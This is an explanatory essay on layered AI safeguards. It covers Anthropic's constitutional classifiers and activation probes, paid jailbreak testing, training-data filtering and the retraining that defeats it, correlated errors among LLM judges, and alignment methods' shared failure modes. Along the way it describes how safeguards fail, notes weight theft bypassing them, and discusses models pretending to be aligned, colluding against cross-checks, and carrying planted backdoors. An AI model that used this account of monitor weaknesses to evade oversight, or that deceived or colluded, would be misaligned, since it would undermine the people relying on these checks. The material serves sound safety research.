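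AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small program can check them, as with the railway timetable. Even a large, unreliable prover does no harm if the checker is sound. The specification is harder to delegate, because someone still has to decide what the code should do, and a full specification of a large operating system would be long enough for mistakes to go unnoticed.

Proofs of narrower properties avoid most of this difficulty. The requirement that a program never read past the end of a list, for example, is short and applies to almost any program. Trying to prove it for CrowdStrike's driver would have exposed the mismatch without a full specification of Falcon. AI may therefore make it practical to rule out particular kinds of fault in large programs well before it can prove those programs fully correct.

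Searching for flaws takes less work than proving that there are none, but it gives weaker assurance. If a kernel has 13,000 faults and a tool finds 99% of them, 130 remain. Most may be harmless, but an attacker may need only one exploitable fault. The same tool would probably leave none of the four or five faults expected in 9,000 lines of code.

Attackers can use these tools too, which pressures companies to distribute each repair before someone exploits the flaw. Faster repairs leave less time for testing and staged releases, which could have contained CrowdStrike's faulty file.

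## Filters against misuse of AI models: Anthropic's classifiers

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can predict it by reading them, whereas a reviewer can read all 9,000 lines of the seL4 kernel. A company that offers such a model to the public adds safeguards around it, because it can't shrink the model and prove it safe. Most of these safeguards are learned models too, with faults of their own, so the protection depends heavily on how often they fail together.

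### How companies guard a deployed model

Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. Some users try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers anyway. Companies therefore also run classifiers that check conversations as they happen and can block an answer.

Monitoring afterwards can find what these filters miss. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic wants the data partly to detect new attacks and attacks spread across many requests, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time could easily miss. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones.

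Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were one classifier that checked the user's request and another that checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals.

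*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the pair reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the second figure as 4.4%. The model's own training therefore failed on 86% of attempts, and the training and the classifiers both failed on 4.4%. This means the classifiers missed about 5% of the attempts that got past the training (4.4/86). The calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently, because the researchers measured the joint failures directly.

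The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

### Reading the answer in context

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that checking requests and answers separately left gaps. For example, the answer "now add the second ingredient" looks harmless when a classifier checks it without the request that shows which ingredients the user asked about.

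An exchange classifier closes this gap by checking the request and then the answer. It reads the answer as the model writes it, a few tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, with the whole conversation as context. It can stop an answer partway through.

Replacing two classifiers with one simplified the design, and in Anthropic's tests attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per query. The single classifier could do better than the pair because each of the old classifiers had seen only some of the evidence. But it used a larger model to read the answers, so it took 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

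### A cheap test on the model's internal activations

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = W·ψ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe converts the score z into p, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training the probe finds the values of W and b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

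The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Some harmful exchanges also begin harmlessly. Because the label "harmful" covers the whole exchange, ordinary training would push the probe toward middling scores on openings that harmful and harmless exchanges share. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Removing either change made the probe perform worse.

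### The path of a request

Suppose a nursing student asks how a certain poison affects the heart. The guarded model starts to answer, and the probe scores the exchange as the answer grows. If the score stays below a threshold, the student gets the answer and no other classifier looks at it. If the score rises above the threshold, the system passes the exchange to a second stage, an exchange classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

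z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The scores are log-odds, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50%. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% (z = 2.20) and the classifier puts it at 20% (z = −1.39), the final score is 0.58, or about 64%. The system blocks the answer if the final score is above the threshold. The weighted average reflects how confident each detector is, unlike a vote between two yes-or-no signals.

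Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in live use. The probe can raise so many false alarms because most of them use only a little extra computing time.

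However, the classifier can't correct all of the probe's mistakes. A harmful exchange that scores below the first threshold never reaches the classifier, so for such exchanges the system works like a both-of-two rule. The low first threshold makes this less serious, since the probe only has to place a harmful exchange among the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused |
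|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| one exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05% in the final one, but the improvement is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

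### Tests by paid attackers

Anthropic measured robustness by paying people to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The attackers had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and a strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

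Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no strategy succeeded on all eight questions.

These counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the final system were no better than the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were no better than the cascade of two text classifiers, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. The tests therefore give some evidence that the final system is better than the old pair, but they can't show whether replacing the small text classifier with a probe made the system harder to beat.

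The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models, and before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards to favour strategies that worked on more questions. Cunningham and colleagues think it made little difference which model was guarded, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

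### What the two detectors have in common

The classifier is a separate model that reads text, while the probe reads the internal state of the guarded model. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible because a model has to infer what a user wants before it can answer usefully, and its activations may reflect that even when the wording is misleading. The detectors also differ in their false alarms, with the probe flagging harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did.

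But the probe and the text classifiers shared training data. In the main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the conversations they had used for the text classifiers. The labels came from another text classifier, so the probe was partly learning to imitate a text classifier. The choice of labels may not matter much, since the original labels gave similar results.

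The shared constitution is probably a more serious weakness. If its rules leave out a danger, the training conversations are unlikely to include it, and both detectors may miss it. The paired units on the Airbus A330 had a similar weakness, because they ran different programs but followed the same flawed specification.

The probe also depends on the model it monitors. If that model doesn't recognise a request as dangerous, it is less likely to refuse, and its activations may give the probe little to detect, so the model's training and the probe could fail together. This is less of a problem for the classifier because it is a separate model, although Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the same developer and may well share some errors.

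All of these parts also depend on the software that connects them. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in this software could let harmful answers through even when the classifiers worked correctly. Similarly, the dry generators at Fukushima Daiichi were useless because their switchgear was under water.

### Evidence for combining them

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training. They set each detector and each combination of detectors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that none could do better simply by refusing more.

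The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier gave the best result, substantially better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers improved results only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

This is close to a direct comparison between adding a different kind of detector and adding another of the same kind, and the different kind worked better. That may be partly because the probe was a better detector than the smaller text classifier. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were, which suggests that the difference in kind helped too.

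That correlation covers all the recorded attacks, including those that both detectors caught easily, but the protection from combining them depends on how many attacks both miss. If two detectors each missed 1.4% of attacks and their misses had a correlation of only 0.2, about 15 times as many attacks would get past both as if the misses were independent.

The comparison probably favours the combination slightly, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they tested it on. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so this bias should be small. The fixed set of attacks is a greater concern, because the people who wrote them had probably been trying to fool text classifiers, not a probe. Attackers who knew about the probe might find more cases that defeat both.

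### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the company's classifiers, probe or monitoring, so a single theft would disable all three. Anyone can do the same if the developer publishes the weights. Filtering the training data avoids this common cause of failure, because the model can't reveal information that was removed before training.

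In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the suspect documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones. This version used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

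The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the targeted subjects and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues then combined filtering with circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. The two safeguards fail in different ways. Filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, while models with circuit-breaking generally could not. But circuit-breaking soon wore off with further training, even on harmless encyclopedia text, and training on that text did not undo the filtering. Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of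 attacks than models with either one.

However, no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model on dangerous material and gave it the passage. The camera and microphone protected the fence well only because fog and high wind never occurred together, whereas an attacker can often create the conditions that defeat both safeguards at once.

The researchers also tried another safeguard, which did not help. They trained some models on documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to obscure whatever knowledge remained. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps by making them more familiar with biology in general.

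All these results come from small models and from harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The list of terms also came from documents associated with the main test, so the filter may have suited that test unusually well.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test filtering together with conversation classifiers, but the two should complement each other. A classifier can detect a dangerous passage that a user supplies, and filtering still works after someone steals the weights. Filtering's main drawback is that it removes the knowledge for everyone, including medical researchers. Filtered models can still use text that users supply, so companies could give trusted users a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

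### The classifiers on Anthropic's current models

Anthropic's most capable public model in late 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic could not offer both versions so easily if it had filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

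The safeguards on this line of models began with Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic called them an extension of its earlier classifiers but did not mention a probe or explain how the system combined scores in its announcement. The cost and refusal figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not apply to the newer models.

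When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a risky request, a less capable model answers instead. False alarms therefore do less harm, so Anthropic could set the classifiers more cautiously. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at first, but they caught most questions about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones. Skilled attackers have still sometimes defeated layered filters, including those on Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique used against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases.

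In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised version. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

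A change to one document had altered the classifier's behaviour across a whole field, and a mistake in that document could have had equally wide effects. Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally responded to harmful requests.

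## AI models that check other AI models

Anthropic develops both its models and the classifiers that guard them, so the two may share some errors. A company could instead use a checker from a competitor, much as Airbus had different teams build its two types of flight-control computer. Language models already grade other models' answers, supply rewards for training them and monitor them in use. These checks often rely on the two models disagreeing, so they miss errors that both make. Whether another company's model counts as a different safeguard therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

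### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
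| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

If two models both get a HELM question wrong, they have a one-in-three chance of picking the same answer at random, because each question has three wrong options. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance agreement is lower. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models sold by different companies may therefore have a common origin that buyers can't see.

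Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' errors were strongly correlated here too. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a language model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of this overlap may not have been error, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

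The researchers used a regression to find out which models agree most. A regression estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic added to the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
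| both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, how often two models chose the same wrong answer depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. The regression implies that, on questions both models get wrong, two accurate models from different companies would choose the same answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company.

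Accuracy could have this effect even in models with nothing else in common. A weak model may guess among all the wrong options, while a strong one rules out the absurd ones and chooses one that is nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the reason for a shared error matters little when one model checks another, because a checker that chooses the same wrong answer still raises no alarm.

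These models are now old. The most recent ones in the hiring test included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude from October 2024. The exact percentages may not apply to current models, but studies from 2026 have found similar overlap in newer ones.

### What a dependent checker misses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 10 wrong. A second model, which also has a 10% error rate, answers the same questions, and an engineer investigates every disagreement. If the second model's errors are independent, it will get about one of those 10 questions wrong, and when it does, it will choose the same wrong answer as the first model a third of the time. If instead it gets five of the 10 wrong and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on HELM, it repeats three of the errors, and the engineer won't investigate them.

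| Out of 100 questions | Independent checker | Dependent checker |
|---|---|---|
| checker's own errors | 10 | 10 |
| questions both get wrong | 1 | 5 |
| errors repeated, so unnoticed | 0.33 | 3 |
| false alarms | 9 | 5 |
| questions on which the models agree | 81.3 | 88 |

The dependent checker misses nine times as many errors, but it raises fewer false alarms and agrees with the model more often. A company that chose its checker by agreement with the model would therefore choose the worse one.

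Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

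Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over a question's options. a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. c_obs is the observed agreement, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models.

If each model in the example puts all its probability on one option, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 0.813. The independent checker agrees with the model exactly that often, so κ is 0. For the dependent checker, κ is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

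### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge received higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy (0.35 to 0.65).

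One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found a related bias when a judge marks other models against its own answers. It overrates less accurate models because it accepts errors it shares with them, and underrates more accurate models because it rejects their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

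Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use this method to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The small models, already trained on each task, had an average accuracy of 79.2%, while the large models started at 75.1%. After learning from the small models' labels, the large models reached 82.5%.

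The gains were larger when the two models made less similar errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. This may be because a teacher that makes different errors from its student has more information that the student lacks.

Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown similarity to be the cause of the judges' bias or the smaller training gains. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

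### Larger panels and newer models

If one checker misses too much, a company could use several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately:

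n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The published counts imply that the judges chose the same wrong answer on 29 of these items, so 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. The three most correlated pairs were Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek, all pairs of models from different companies. On average, pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

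Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair shares exactly one error. All three may fail on the same question, or there may be no question that all three get wrong. A company that relies on three checkers therefore needs to count how often all three fail together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also tested a smaller group of models on 79 science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers,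 all of them failed on 10 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide joint failures, because in a large group some model is likely to guess correctly.

Some of the failures in mathematics may be marking errors. An automatic marker that rejects a correct answer because of its format could make every model appear to fail at once. Chen's best model scored only 84%, whereas *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports 96% for a majority vote of four models on the same benchmark.

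### Judges that work differently

A checker that works differently might make different errors even with similar training data. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two kinds of judge that grade work against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Ordinary language models reason before giving a verdict and can explain it, while decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer.

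Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, with three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five models marked essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already marked. They then selected 84 errors about which each decision model had been most confident, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items.

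| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they allow for each judge's general habits. If a language model often gave a 3 to essays that people had given a 4, the researchers expected it to repeat that error often by chance.

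This overlap limits the benefit of combining the judges. In a cascade, a decision model judges every case and passes the doubtful ones to a language model, much as Anthropic's probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier. When the second stage was a language model of the tier in the table, no cascade was more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. Cascades can still save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the decision models.

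The two kinds of judge may be more similar than they seem. The Decider is a further-trained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and some of its training data came from a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for flaws that AI models have in common. Most developers train on large parts of the public internet, so all their models can learn the same common misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and offers shared training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as explanations. But these correlations are weak evidence of shared flaws, because good forecasters also err together. If two forecasters both correctly give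 a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, both are wrong by the same amount. A better test would train otherwise similar models on different data.

Ambiguous questions are another possible cause, since a judge may be "wrong" only because people disagree about the answer. Ambiguity probably explains many of the shared errors with rubrics. Where Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Ambiguity explains less of Kohli's result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

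The instructions may also be incomplete. Human raters put 36% of their marks for one set of essays in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the text the judges received. But the Decider used the same text and marked these essays about as accurately as a human rater, so the missing conventions can't be the whole explanation.

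Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share errors that neither made. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, the test behind the HELM figures, with an earlier review that had flagged 6.25% of them as mislabelled. Two perfect models would give the same answers to those questions and be marked wrong on every one. If a model's measured error rate is 20%, faulty keys could account for almost a third of its apparent errors, and probably for more of the errors it shares with another accurate model. This may partly explain why agreement appears to rise with accuracy.

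Faulty answer keys don't fully explain the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, made without answer options. The errors of different models had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 by the more reliable measures, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

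### Choosing a better checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing the company may help so little. When two models accept false claims at different rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula for safeguards whose failures have correlation ρ becomes:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The checker's error rate affects both terms, but the correlation affects only the second. The table applies the formula to a model that accepts 20% of false claims, using the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between model families.

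| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| another family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In tests of 15 models, the models' judgements were read with two methods, both using probes on internal activations. With the first method, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the second, pairs from different families accepted more (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Probes made fewer shared errors than the models' written answers, but only because they were more accurate.

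Mixing models helps more reliably when they are similarly accurate. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model alone, and the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When some models are weaker, they can outvote the best one. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that votes among three models were more accurate than the best of the three in fewer than 10% of combinations on each of three benchmarks. These results concern only the accuracy of votes, and a weak model can still be useful if its disagreements lead someone to find errors that the stronger models share.

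How a company uses the checker also matters. Liu had each of the four models solve the problem without seeing the answers it would check. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the models' agreement selected the right answer from 12 candidates 57% of the time, compared with 30% when a single model scored the candidates. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, probably because a wrong calculation can end in many different numbers.

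They did so on 14% of general-knowledge questions, but that figure may be too high. The panel answered only 46% of these questions correctly, while Chen found that one member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on the same benchmark. Liu may therefore have marked some answers incorrectly.

Superficial changes to the checkers seem to do little to make their errors more independent. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports better results than majority voting from giving less weight to judges that tend to fail together, but weighting can't recover a correct answer that no judge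 gave.

Checking whether models contradict themselves can expose some of their shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that this test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the subject. The test can't detect shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

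New evidence can also break a false consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) took medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed, and repeated each question with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Between 14% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers.

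When the evidence changes a unanimous answer, it is better to have a person review the answer than to replace it, because most unanimous answers are correct. On one benchmark, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong. Among 1,000 such answers, at the measured rates, the evidence would change about 19 to 36 of the 134 wrong ones and about 29 to 48 of the 866 correct ones. A doctor would have to review fewer than 90 answers instead of 1,000, but roughly 100 wrong ones would go unreviewed.

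## Methods of aligning AI models, and how they could fail together

Alignment is the attempt to train or design a model so that it acts as its developers intend. It aims to prevent bad behaviour rather than catch it by checking the model's answers. Many researchers now doubt that any single alignment method will be reliable enough for very capable AI, so they hope to combine several. This helps only if the methods don't all fail under the same conditions.

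In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to work out where AI alignment methods would fail together. They judged which of seven failure modes could defeat each of seven methods. They knew of no earlier study devoted to the question.

### The seven methods

The most established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the first model more likely to give such answers. Training from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judges with an AI model that follows written principles. Anthropic uses a document of principles, *Claude's Constitution*, to train its models, and acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match it. In weak-to-strong training, which Goel and colleagues tested, a weaker model teaches a stronger one.

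Debate and iterated amplification are meant to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that existing AI models can do, then combines the results. A new model learns from the combined results to do the whole task, then helps the person with harder ones.

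In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns in a model's internal activations that accompany a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. One version is circuit-breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtered training data. Finally, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world.

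### Which conditions defeat which methods

Dung and Mai chose seven failure modes that could affect many methods at once.

| Failure mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| cost | developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the method, including in lost performance |
| capability | AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps |
| deception | models start pretending to be aligned early in training |
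| collusion | AI systems cooperate to undermine the checks they perform on each other |
| emergent misalignment | training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas |
| evaluation | judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it |
| generalisation | models apply their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways |

In the ratings below, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the method.

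| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
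| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Alignment methods can fail under the same condition for different reasons. Human feedback fails with extremely capable models because people can't tell whether the models' answers are true. Weak-to-strong training is more vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability, which could leave the current model too weak to supervise the next one. Debate should work for longer, but Dung and Mai doubt that it would work indefinitely, because a gorilla could not judge a debate between two people.

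Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical ratings. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge collection of text, and they need someone or something to judge the model's work. They are cheap and easy to combine, so a developer could use all three and gain much less protection than one would expect from three methods.

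Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence of such joint failures. In a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues gave models a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour, and against deliberately difficult prompts could all fail to remove the backdoor, even when combined. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the study does not show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

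Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. If a model is pretending to be aligned, its opponent in a debate might expose it, whereas representation engineering is applied after the model has learned its abilities, and the pretence might go undetected. Collusion between the debaters wouldn't affect representation engineering, which doesn't depend on them. Dung and Mai see this pair as a large opportunity, but they knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate. It is also unclear whether adding a small amount of debate training to the usual process would be enough.

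Representation engineering and Scientist AI have even less in common. They share no failure mode in the table, even if every "unclear" is counted as a "yes". Researchers could probably use both together, since Scientist AI would still be a neural network and representation engineering could be applied to it. But if a company rejected Scientist AI because of its cost, it would be relying on representation engineering alone.

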